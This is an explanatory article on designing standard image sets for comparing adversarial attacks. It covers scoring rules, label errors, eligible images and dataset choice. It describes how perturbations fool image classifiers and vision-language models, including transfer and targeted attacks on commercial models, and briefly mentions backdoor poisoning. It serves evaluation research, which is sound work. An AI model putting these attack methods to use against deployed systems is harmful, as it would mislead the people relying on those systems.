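# Building standard image sets for comparing adversarial attacks: verified labels, graded difficulty and unambiguous subjects

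## What a standard attack image set is and why studies need one

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate, usually faint alteration to a picture that makes the model misidentify what it shows. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example or, more plainly, an attacked image, and the original a clean image. They have published well over a hundred attack methods, and they judge a new one mainly by its success rate, the share of test images on which it works. A standard attack image set is a fixed collection of photographs, with checked answers and a stated rule for success, that anyone can use to measure a method's success rate and compare it with others.

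### How an attack works

The usual illustration of an adversarial attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a clean photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, GoogLeNet labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

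The pattern is not random. Its formula is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the classifier's internal parameters and J a measure of the classifier's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the error worse. The attack then moves each value by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction. One such step does almost nothing, but a photograph has many thousands of pixel values and the steps add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the total push is εmn, which grows with n even though no single value has moved by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out.

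The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136. Papers often write this budget as 16/255, about 6% of the range, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, treat it as common practice. The panda example used a much smaller ε, equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record.

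An attack with a budget of 16 makes small but visible changes. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered images more than half the time at budgets of 4 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8. A study that uses a budget of 16 should therefore claim that people still recognise the subject, not that they cannot see the change.

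An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) illustrates targeted attacks with a photograph of bananas that a classifier labels a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which tiny pattern the attacker adds. Producing a chosen answer is much harder than causing any error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest that was the origin of a 1,000-image set still in wide use. The same team won both attack tracks, scoring 78% with its untargeted entry and 40% with its targeted entry.

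Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute the gradient directly. This is rarely possible against a commercial system, so the attacker instead uses a transfer attack, computing the attacked image on other models and hoping it also works on the commercial one. Transfer attacks can succeed much less often. Wang and colleagues repeated the panda method in small steps, computing the attack on a classifier called ResNet-50. It succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, on 17.7% against another classifier, Inception-v3, and on 7.5% against ViT, which has a different internal design.

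All of these are classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. The list has 1,000 entries for models trained on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. Checking an answer means comparing it with the photograph's label. A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in free text. Asked what is in the panda photograph, it might write "a bear sitting in the grass", and someone has to decide whether "bear" counts as correct.

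The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded can greatly change the measured success rate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ran a targeted transfer attack on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 100 pairs of images, trying to make the model describe the second image when shown the first. The success rate was 60% when scored with a judge model (a language model used to check whether an answer fits). Matching the answers against human-written keywords for the images gave 69%, 50% or 20%, depending on whether a quarter, half or all of the keywords had to match.

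### What the set records for each image

Six items per image are enough to remove most of this looseness. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed file | cat_0412.png, 299 × 299 pixels | Everyone attacks the same pixels |
| Truth label | cat | The one word recorded as the correct answer |
| Accepted label set | cat, tabby, sofa, couch | Which other answers are also true of the picture |
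| Verification record | three people, working separately, all wrote "cat" | Who checked the label, and whether they agreed |
| Tier | unambiguous | Which images to report this one with |
| Assigned target | kettle | The wrong answer a targeted attack must produce |

The file matters more than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test attacked images held as high-precision decimals, which no ordinary image file can store, and they recommend saving each one as a PNG or JPG before testing it. Rounding to whole numbers can wipe out part of a delicate pattern. Resizing changes pixels too, so a set should state the size at which the budget applies. (Wang and colleagues themselves shrink 299-pixel files to 224.)

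A standard set should also fix each image's target class in advance, because researchers who choose their own targets can unintentionally choose easy ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and attacked each image towards both a random wrong class and the class the model ranked least likely. Those are different tasks, and making a model classify a cat as a lynx is presumably different again.

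The 2017 competition images come with three of the six items: the file, a truth label and a target. These provide much of what is needed to test a classifier with a fixed list of labels. The lack of an accepted label set becomes a problem with free-text answers, because "sofa" is also a correct answer for the cat picture.

### Why two success rates may not rank two attacks

If Team A reports that its attack succeeds 60% of the time, and Team B reports 75% for a different attack on the same model, Team B's attack seems to be ahead by 15 percentage points.

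Team A began with 1,000 photographs and excluded 200 that the model got wrong before any attack. The remaining 800 were eligible because the model answered them correctly, so an attack could change a correct answer to a wrong one. The team accepted any true answer about the picture, so the attack succeeded only when the model's answer was false. It succeeded on 480 of the 800 images, or 60%.

Team B used 1,000 other photographs, kept them all and accepted only one word as correct for each. Its 750 successes include 200 photographs that the model had already misread before the attack. In another 90, the truth label was "desk" and the model answered "monitor" after the attack, but the photograph did show a monitor on the desk. Without those 290, Team B has 460 successes on 800 eligible images, or 57.5%, which turns its 15-point lead into a 2.5-point deficit.

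Even the corrected figures do not show that A's attack is better, because the two teams still used different photographs. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of images alone can matter. They drew random samples of 1,000 from a pool of ImageNet images that seven classifiers had all labelled correctly, and found that transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. That is the largest gap, not a typical one, but it is five times the difference between the two invented teams.

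Published studies test attacks on different image sets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* started with 1,000 random images and dropped those a model misclassified. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used 496 images that five classifiers all got right with at least 0.98 confidence, a choice meant to keep random changes from succeeding. The same attack would probably look weaker on the second set. The choice of images also affects tests of defences. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the same defence gave better accuracy when the test set held more images that were hard to perturb.

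There is good evidence that loose comparisons have misled the field, though most of it concerns factors other than the images. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient. Papers introducing later attacks of this type had used several transformed copies per step for the new method but only one for the earlier methods they compared it with. When all the methods used the same number of copies, the earliest, DI, beat every later one tested. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found that the ranking of attacks changed when they were tested on more than one family of model. To address the same lack of consistency, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested more than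 30 methods on 25 models in a single benchmark. Three years later, Wang and colleagues still saw no standard framework.

When two results disagree, a shared image set can rule out the images, the labels and the scoring rule as explanations. The models and the attack settings could still explain the disagreement. A shared set would not have revealed the problem with DI, because unequal settings make a comparison unfair on any photographs.

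### Hard to recognise and hard to attack

An image's "difficulty" can mean how hard it is to recognise or how hard it is to attack, and the two probably run in opposite directions. A half-hidden animal at dusk is hard to recognise, as is a kitchen counter with fifteen things on it. An image is hard to attack if the attacker needs a large budget to change the model's answer, or cannot change it at all. Plain pictures of a single object are usually expected to be hard to attack, because the model is nearly certain of its answer. Images that are hard to recognise are expected to be easy to attack, because a small change should be enough to alter the answer when the model scores "otter" only just above "beaver".

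In an early test, *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* graded images by how long people had to see them before they could name the object. Images that people recognised from a brief flash resisted attack better than images that took several seconds, and defences helped the easy images more. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* used the same measure and found that nearly 90% of models' benchmark performance came from images that are easy for people. If both findings hold, the usual test collections contain few of the images on which attacks do best.

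However, the result rests on the area under a curve of accuracy against budget, and models misclassify more of the hard images even at a budget of zero. The curve for hard images starts lower, so the area under it can be smaller even if the attack does no extra damage. Counting only eligible images would be a cleaner test. Viewing time also measures only one kind of difficulty. It does not separate ambiguity (careful people disagree about the right word) from clutter (other things in the picture compete with the subject), and the two may affect an attack differently.

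However, an image that models classify correctly is not necessarily hard to disturb. All seven classifiers in the study by Ozbulak and colleagues correctly classified all 19,025 images in the pool, yet plain noise or a shift in contrast, with no attack, changed at least one classifier's label for about half of them. (The limit on the change was 38, more than twice the usual 16.) Images that are clear to people can also be disturbed. Nobody would mistake the bananas for a crocodile, but a classifier did when a tiny pattern was added to its input. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* argues for this reason that adversarial examples are neither hard nor ambiguous images, and objects to a popular collection of unaltered but difficult photographs called "Natural Adversarial Examples".

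A standard set has to keep an image's difficulty for people separate from its difficulty for attacks, because the link between the two is an expectation to test. The difficulty tier should record how hard the clean image is for people, regardless of how any attack performs. Otherwise a team could raise its success rate by choosing murkier photographs, and readers could not tell that from a better attack.

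Researchers building such a set first define what counts as a successful attack, because that definition determines which labels the images need. They then choose a collection, draw a sample, label the images, have people check the labels, and sort the images into difficulty tiers, with the unambiguous ones set apart. Comparing attacks makes sense only after people have also looked at the attacked images.

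## Defining a successful attack before choosing images

Researchers use three main rules to score adversarial attacks. They can count every attacked image that the model gets wrong, only the errors on images it got right before the attack, or only the images for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer.

### Counting every wrong answer

The simplest is the raw rule, which the organisers of the 2017 competition used for untargeted attacks. For one model f and N images,

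raw success rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

where x′ᵢ is the i-th attacked image and yᵢ its truth label. The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. In words, the rate is the number of attacked images whose answer differs from the truth label, divided by the number of images.

Kurakin and colleagues averaged this figure over the defending classifiers that other teams had entered. The average doesn't show how much an attack's success varied between defences. The winning attack averaged 78% but succeeded only 14% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up averaged less than half a point lower and never fell below 34% against any defence.

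The formula does not refer to the clean image, so the raw rule counts any wrong answer as a success, including one the model would have given anyway. The do-nothing baseline, which is the success rate a rule gives on unaltered images, measures how much this matters. Within the competition, a baseline above zero did limited harm because every team attacked the same images and faced the same classifiers. It does more harm when readers compare the score with one from another study, or take it as the share of images that the attack caused the model to misclassify.

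Wrong labels can raise the do-nothing baseline even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 images are mislabelled (cats recorded as dogs, say) and that the model names the true object in every unaltered image. Its answers differ from the labels on the 120 mislabelled images, so the baseline is 12%. If an attack then changes half of the model's answers, spread evenly over the set, it changes 440 answers on the 880 correctly labelled images. The 120 mislabelled images also count as successes, whether or not the attack affected them, except in the rare case where a new answer matches the wrong label. The total is 560 successes, or 56%.

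### Counting only eligible images

The conditional rule leaves out the images that the model got wrong before the attack:

conditional success rate = Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ] / Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

The success rate is the number of images on which the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, divided by the number of eligible images. An answer counts as right if it matches the label. In the example, the 120 mislabelled images are not eligible because the model's answer, though true, does not match the label. The attack succeeds on 440 of the 880 eligible images, or 50%.

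Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, adopt the conditional rule to separate the effect of an attack from the classifier's ordinary errors. They also give an identity: accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − conditional success rate). If b is the do-nothing baseline under the raw rule and c the conditional rate, it follows that

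raw rate = b + (1 − b) · c

provided that the attack never accidentally corrects an answer. The raw rate exceeds the conditional one by b(1 − c), a gap that closes as the attack gets stronger. Weak attacks therefore gain the most from the raw rule, as the invented set shows:

| Share of answers the attack changes | Raw rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 2% | 13.8% | 2% |
| 50% | 56% | 50% |
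| 90% | 91.2% | 90% |

Something like this seems to have happened in a recent benchmark on the 2017 competition set. Wang and colleagues define an attack as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, but they score by the raw rule. The repeated-step attack that scored 7.5% on ViT scored 39.7% on a model that had been trained on attacked images to make it resistant. Many other attacks, weak and strong, scored between 39% and 44% on the same model, probably because it misreads nearly 40% of the images even without an attack.

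If the comparison's do-nothing baseline were 39.5%, the single-step panda method, with a raw score of 40.0%, would have a conditional rate of about 0.8%. GRA, the best gradient-based attack in the comparison, scored 49.7% and would have a conditional rate of about 17%. GRA would then be about twenty times as effective as the panda method, though its raw score is only about a quarter higher.

The choice of rule hardly matters when the model makes few errors before the attack and the attack is strong. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacked images on people, an attack called ACA cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%. By the formula above, its success rate is 73.4% under the raw rule and 73.1% under the conditional one. Another attack in the same work succeeded on only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%) against a more resistant model. With so few successes, 30 images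 misclassified beforehand would make up more than a quarter of them.

The conditional rule is also common beyond photographs, under several names. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, calls it the "fooling rate" and traces the measure back through "attack success rate" and "error rate". It then averages the rate over classes, so a class with few images counts as much as a large one. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks, uses the same rule to keep a model's existing errors from inflating the result. Wang and colleagues also call their raw figure an attack success rate, so a measure's name does not reliably identify its formula.

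### When the model has learned the wrong label

The conditional rule removes a mislabelled image only if the model's prediction differs from the label. Models learn from collections that also contain labelling mistakes, and may repeat them. Suppose the model has learned 40 of the 120 wrong labels, so it predicts "dog" for 40 cats labelled "dog". Those images become eligible because the predictions match the labels, and the total rises from 880 to 920.

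An attack that moves the model from "dog" to "cat" on one of these images has corrected the model, but it counts as a success under the rule. In the worst case, the weak attack that changes 2% of answers on correctly labelled images, about 18 of them, would also correct all 40 learned mistakes. It would then score 58 out of 920, or 6.3%, and more than two thirds of its successes would be corrections. An attack that changed half of the answers everywhere would still score 50%, though up to 20 of its 460 successes could be corrections.

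The do-nothing test cannot detect this problem. A classifier that always classifies the same file the same way has a baseline of zero under the conditional rule, however bad the labels are. Finding the 40 cats requires checking the labels against the photographs. *SCOOTER* uses reworked ImageNet labels in its tests.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions of an adversarial example that help to locate the fault:

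- **Prediction change:** the model's answer to the attacked image differs from its answer to the clean one.
- **Corrupted instance:** the answer to the attacked image differs from the truth about the clean one.
- **Error region:** the answer is wrong about what the attacked image itself shows.

They note that the three definitions nearly coincide when a classifier is accurate and the attack leaves the subject recognisable. The definitions give different results when the classifier has learned a labelling mistake. Suppose a cat is labelled "dog" and the classifier has learned to call it a dog. If an attack changes the answer to "cat", the prediction has changed and no longer matches the recorded label, but the new answer is correct. The error-region definition would not count this as a success, but applying it requires people to look at the attacked images.

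### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks the 2017 organisers counted an image only if the model gave the assigned target tᵢ:

targeted success rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ ]

This rule measures control over the answer, so an attack that makes the classifier label every cat as a random wrong animal scores close to zero. The formula does not use the truth label, so labelling errors do less harm than under the raw rule, unless the target is what the picture really shows.

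How much harder the targeted rule is to satisfy depends on the setting. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, with full access to classifiers of 10 to 30 classes, found that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger image changes than untargeted ones. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) found a far greater difference in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They paired 1,000 ImageNet images at random and tried to make a model describe the second image of each pair when shown the first. With changes limited to about 13 on the 0–255 scale, their untargeted attack succeeded on 93% of images against Phi-3.5-Vision and their targeted attack on 2%.

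The do-nothing baseline of a targeted rule is usually small, but it varies with the pair of classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured it for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a model's training data so that a trigger pattern makes the model give a chosen answer. When shown images with the trigger, a model trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats. A 7% success rate would therefore be 6.9 percentage points above the baseline for the first pair, but only 0.9 points above it for the second.

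Free-text answers are more awkward to score, because the target object may already be in the photograph. Suppose the truth label is "cat", the target is "kettle", and there is a kettle on the windowsill behind the cat. A vision-language model might describe the clean image as "a cat sitting near a kettle". A rule that searches the answer for "kettle" would count this as a success, even though the image hasn't been attacked. If 50 of 1,000 images are like this, the success rate without any attack is 5%, more than twice the rate Zini and colleagues measured for their attack on Phi-3.5-Vision.

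The remedy is to also run the model on the clean image, and to exclude the image if the answer already contains the target. *InfraPatch* (2026), on attacks against models adapted to infrared images, does this for three kinds of task. In classification, the clean answer must be correct and must not be the target. In free description, the clean text must not mention the target or a listed synonym. For the question "Is there a *t* in the image?", the clean answer must be "no", and only a clear change to "yes" counts as a success. The formula in *InfraPatch* omits excluded images from the success rate entirely, but a sentence beside it includes them in the denominator. With 50 exclusions and 190 successes among the other 950 images, the rate is 20% by the formula and 19% by the sentence.

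Checking the clean answer is still not quite enough. The model may leave the kettle out of its first description and mention it after the attack, though both descriptions are true. Builders can prevent this by choosing photographs that don't contain the target object. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) describes a set drawn from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several marked objects in each. The set excludes images that contain possible target categories. A set that supports targeted attacks therefore needs a list of the other objects in each picture, or at least confirmation that the assigned target is absent.

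Researchers must also decide whether the target has to replace the subject or only appear alongside it. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) asks the model four separate questions about each attacked image: what the main object is, how it would describe the image in one sentence, whether the target is present and whether the original object is present. The last question shows whether the target replaced the original object, since a model may report both a cat and a kettle. *VisInject* (2026) uses a judge model to compare the clean and attacked answers. The judge gives one grade for damage, which is how far the answers differ, and another for control, which is whether the target concept appears only in the attacked answer.

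### Scoring without a truth label

Some studies of vision-language models use the model's own answer on the clean image as the reference. For their untargeted attack, Zini and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether the descriptions of the attacked and original images differed in meaning. This is the prediction-change definition applied to sentences. It needs no truth label, so labelling errors cannot affect it, but it counts a change from a wrong description to a right one as a success. The measured success rate can also be above zero without any attack, because the model may word its answer differently each time and the judge may mistake a new wording for a new meaning. Describing every clean image twice and having the judge compare the two descriptions would measure this baseline rate.

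*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) judges attacks against the correct answer in one task and against the model's original output in another, so the two success percentages measure different things. For matching images with captions, it counts originally correct matches that drop out of the top results. For locating the part of an image that a phrase describes, it counts a success when the regions chosen before and after the attack overlap too little, whether or not the first region was right.

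Asking about one named object avoids much of the difficulty with wording. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object was detectable before the attack, then asked "Is there any [label] in the image?" After the attack, the model LLaVA detected only 1.7% of the objects. A second question about another object in the picture would help, since an attack that made the model answer "no" to everything would score just as well.

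An evaluation can also do without a success threshold. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, scored how similar LLaVA's captions were to human-written ones. The average was 0.722 for clean images and 0.268 after one attack. The clean score is the baseline, and nobody has to judge borderline answers right or wrong. But an average does not show whether the attack ruined some captions or slightly damaged them all, and it does not convert into a success rate.

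### Whose correct answers decide eligibility

Models make different mistakes, so the conditional rule gives each one a different set of eligible images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used one list of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. ResNet-50 classified 766 of them correctly, and an XCiT-S12 classifier trained to resist attacks classified 731 correctly. The two models could share as few as 497 eligible images.

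In a transfer attack, which images are eligible should depend on the model under test, not the model used to compute the adversarial image. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only fake images that the detector under attack classified as fake before the attack. It argues that this makes detectors with different clean accuracy easier to compare. This is only partly true, because the images left for a less accurate detector may be mainly the easy ones.

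A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Model P gets 900 images right, and model Q gets 700 of those 900 right. An attack fools P on 100 of the 700 shared images and on 120 of the 200 that only P gets right, or 24% of its 900. It fools Q on 120 of its 700, or 17%. P looks weaker by these rates, but on the 700 shared images the attack fools P less often than Q, 14% of the time compared with 17%.

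The alternative is to use the intersection, the images that every model in the study classifies correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) comes close, using 1,000 ImageNet images that its models classify with nearly 100% accuracy and counting success over all the attacked images. With so few clean errors, the raw and conditional rules give almost the same success rate. But the intersection shrinks as models are added, and it loses any image that is hard for even one of them. It also changes whenever the list of models does, which is a serious drawback for a set meant to be used for years.

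Per-model image sets are fair for comparing two attacks on the same model, because both attacks are tested on the same eligible images, and these sets discard the fewest photographs. Comparing how well two models resist attack requires using only the images eligible for both. If researchers publish each model's answers for the clean and attacked versions of every image, readers can calculate results either way.

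## Choosing the collection: ImageNet, COCO and purpose-made sets

Researchers usually test attacks on photographs from ImageNet, COCO or the public part of the 2017 competition set, but they can also collect new ones. Most scoring rules require a correct label for each image, and scoring free-text answers also requires knowing what else is in the image. The three existing sources differ a good deal on both points.

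| | ImageNet validation images | COCO | 2017 set, public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the makers found images | Web searches for one class at a time | Flickr searches, mostly for pairs of objects | New collection for the competition |
| Where the label came from | The search query; crowd workers confirmed it | Workers marked every listed category they saw | A classifier's answer; people confirmed it |
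| Objects marked per image | 1.9 (in a 2026 re-annotation) | 7.7 | One label, no count |
| Licence | Many different copyright owners | Varies, listed per photograph | Listed per photograph |
| Resolution | Varies | Usually up to 640 pixels on the longer side | 299 × 299 pixels |
| Open to model developers since | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |

### ImageNet

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into concepts, and its images come from web searches. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1,000-class version. No class in it includes another, so it has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. The team searched for each class using its WordNet synonyms. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added variants such as "whippet greyhound" and translated the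 queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then read a definition of each concept and marked the images that contained it. Several people voted on each image, and subtle classes needed more votes (perhaps five for a Burmese cat, fewer for a cat).

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the query therefore fixed the proposed label before any worker looked at the photograph. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues add in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024) that the workers saw no alternative labels. The paper shows one photograph from the class "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a monitor, a printer and a desk. The workers had no reason to reject it, because it does contain a mouse and their instructions encouraged them to accept images regardless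 of clutter.

An ImageNet label can be true but somewhat arbitrary. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images and found only five errors, but a label can pass that check without being the word most people would choose. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 validation images and labeled each object separately. They conclude that the original label typically follows the search query used to find the image and often does not name the most prominent object. A third of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

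The new ReImageNet annotations make the collection much more useful for tests in which a model names a single subject. Exactly one label is valid for 31,448 of the images, and for 28,685 of those it matches the original label. A builder who draws from these 28,685 gets images with one listed subject and keeps the labels that earlier studies used.

A photograph with one valid label may still contain things outside ImageNet's classes. It may also contain a small background object that was never recorded, because the annotators marked only objects that stand out at first sight. An earlier instruction to mark everything had made the result depend on how hard each person looked. A missing object matters if its class is the target of a targeted attack. ReImageNet marks objects that a person notices immediately as "dominant", and a builder can require that mark. Sometimes the only listed object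 in a photograph, such as a bottle cap, does not have it.

Cropping is another way to get single subjects. Volkov and colleagues discarded object boxes that overlapped, then enlarged each remaining box as far as possible without touching another. This gave 38,628 pictures with exactly one marked object, covering 82% of the original photograph on average. But the classifier EVA-02 named 91.4% of the full images correctly and only 77.8% of these crops. Some of the crops centre on minor objects that it did not have to recognise to score correctly on the full images. An attack study using these crops would have more images to choose from, but a smaller share would be eligible.

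### COCO

For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted everyday scenes instead of posed subjects. A search for "dog" mostly returns large dogs in the middle of the frame, so they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", or for an object together with a type of scene. The results often contained many other objects. Workers removed the posed pictures that remained, and the team took at most five photographs by the same person from any short period.

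COCO's categories are words that people commonly use. To help find them, the team asked children aged four to eight to name everything they could see around them. The team settled on 91 categories and released outlines for 80. These categories suit one-word naming better than ImageNet's, since most people would call a Sealyham terrier a dog. But ImageNet classifiers have no "dog" or "person" class, so a builder who tests them on COCO has to decide which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes count as each COCO category.

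Labelling in COCO started from the photograph rather than from a search query. Each worker went through groups such as animals and furniture, and dragged an icon onto one example of every category present. Eight workers did this for each image, and the team provisionally accepted a category if at least one of them had marked it. Other workers then marked the remaining examples, traced the outline of each one, and rejected false or careless outlines. Lin and colleagues estimate that eight people found over 99% of the categories present.

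COCO's labels are good evidence that an attack's target is absent from a clean image, but only if the target is among the 80 categories that have outlines. Desk, door, mirror and window are among the categories without them, so the annotations cannot rule out a desk, for example.

COCO images contain an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 separate objects. Lin and colleagues report averages of fewer than two categories and 3.0 objects for ImageNet. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% of ImageNet images.

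These ImageNet figures come from a separate 200-class set for object detection, not from the 1,000-class photographs that most attack studies use. Russakovsky and colleagues built the detection set's validation and test images partly by discarding photographs in which the target filled more than half the frame, and took 23% of the images from Flickr searches for scenes such as "kitchenette". For the 1,000-class photographs, ReImageNet has 96,051 boxes on 50,000 images, or 1.9 per image. That count is not quite comparable with COCO's 7.7 either, because ReImageNet puts five or more objects of one class into a single box and leaves out objects that nobody notices at once, while COCO's workers had a magnifying tool for finding small ones. Some of the gap must come from these differences in labelling. The rest reflects a real difference between the photographs, since the two teams searched for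 them so differently.

ImageNet is the better source for naming a single subject, and COCO for scenes with graded clutter. If a set took its plain images from ImageNet and its busy images from COCO, an attack might do better on the busy images for reasons other than clutter, because the two collections also differ in their classes, their labelling and probably their style of photography.

Taking both kinds from COCO avoids this. If 10% of the 40,504 validation images in its 2014 release have one category, there are about 4,000 candidates for the plain group. Many will be unsuitable, because an image of twelve sheep in a field also has only one category. COCO does not mark which object is the subject, so the builder must also choose a truth label for each of the busier images. The outlines help because they show how much of the frame each object fills. Each image also has five captions written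 by people, which are useful for judging free-text answers.

### The 2017 competition set

Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the 2017 competition, needed a task that was large and difficult enough to be interesting, and familiar enough that entrants could reuse existing classifiers and concentrate on attacks and defences. They therefore kept ImageNet's classes. They also collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that nobody could tune an entry to a well-known test. They labelled these with a classifier trained on ImageNet and then checked the labels by hand.

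The organisers released 1,000 of the images, called DEV, when the competition began. Entrants developed their methods on these, and the organisers used them to score three practice rounds in August and September. They kept another 5,000, called FINAL, secret and used them to rank the last submissions on 1 October 2017: 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

The 1,000 images in use today are therefore the practice set. After nine years of public use, they no longer meet the organisers' third requirement. Current scores are also not comparable with those from the original contest, which gave each batch of 100 images a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random. A study that gives every image a budget of 16 makes the attacker's task easier than it was for the contest winner, whose success rate was 78%.

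The method of labelling also affected which images were included. Suppose the organisers had started with 2,000 photographs, of which the classifier labelled 1,600 correctly and 400 wrongly. Checkers who could only accept or reject labels could not correct the 400 wrong ones. If they rejected 380 of those, the set would hold 1,600 correctly labelled images and 20 mislabelled ones.

The classifier was right about 80% of the original photographs, but it agrees with the labels on all 1,620 that remain, including the 20 mistakes. Its do-nothing baseline is zero because the labels are its own answers. Other classifiers with similar training will probably also find the set easier than a random collection, and may be surer of their answers, which would make attacks look weaker. (Kurakin and colleagues mention only checking the labels. If the checkers could also correct them, some of the 400 would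 have returned.)

The other consequence is that the checkers were judging a proposed word, as ImageNet's workers had, though this time the word came from a classifier. A careful person shown a photograph of a monitor on a desk would say yes to "desk" and also to "monitor". A yes confirms that the word is true of the picture, but doesn't show whether the person would have chosen that word or how many others would fit as well.

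Attack papers still rely on this set. Zhao and colleagues took the image pairs for their attack on GPT-6 Astra from it, and ran a further check on 1,000 images. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also uses it. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper that uses the set, describes the 1,000 images as a subset of ImageNet. According to the organisers, this is wrong because the set shares ImageNet's classes but none of its photographs. ReImageNet's boxes and extra labels therefore do not cover these images, and anyone who wants an accepted label set for them has to write one.

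The same paper adds two other sources for testing free-text answers. It takes 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K and uses the five human-written captions that come with each one as reference descriptions. It also uses MME, a set of 1,187 images with two yes/no questions each. Ready-made text needs checking as much as ready-made labels do, and the paper drops every MME question whose correct answer is "no" because many had little to do with the image.

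### Training exposure, licence and resolution

Kisel and colleagues found that some of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are pixel-for-pixel identical to images among its 1.28 million training images. A classifier trained on ImageNet has therefore already seen some of the images that are supposed to be new to it.

Classifiers also learn the errors in a collection's labels. Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet labels, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model. On the single-label images where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02 was correct 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. On the 2,763 where they disagree, EVA-02 gave the new label 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%. These images are hard for every model, which explains the low scores but not why GPT-5.4 did better. EVA-02 has probably learned some of the mistakes in the old labels.

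It is harder to know which images vision-language models were trained on, because their developers rarely publish a full list. LLaVA's developers did say that they built its training conversations around COCO photographs. For a closed commercial model, it is safer to assume that any image made public before training ended may have been in the training data, perhaps with a caption.

A model's earlier exposure to the images matters little when researchers compare two attacks on that model, since both attacks use the same images. It matters more when they compare two models, one of which may have had more exposure to them, or when they want to predict how an attack would perform on unpublished photographs.

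Attacks and defences can also use a collection's training images. For each target, the method of Zhao and colleagues retrieves two similar pictures from COCO's training images and uses them to steer the attack. If the test images also came from that set, the method could retrieve the test image itself. The team that won the defence track in 2017 trained its method on 20,000 ImageNet training images. A standard set should therefore exclude both collections' training images, even when the models being tested have never used them.

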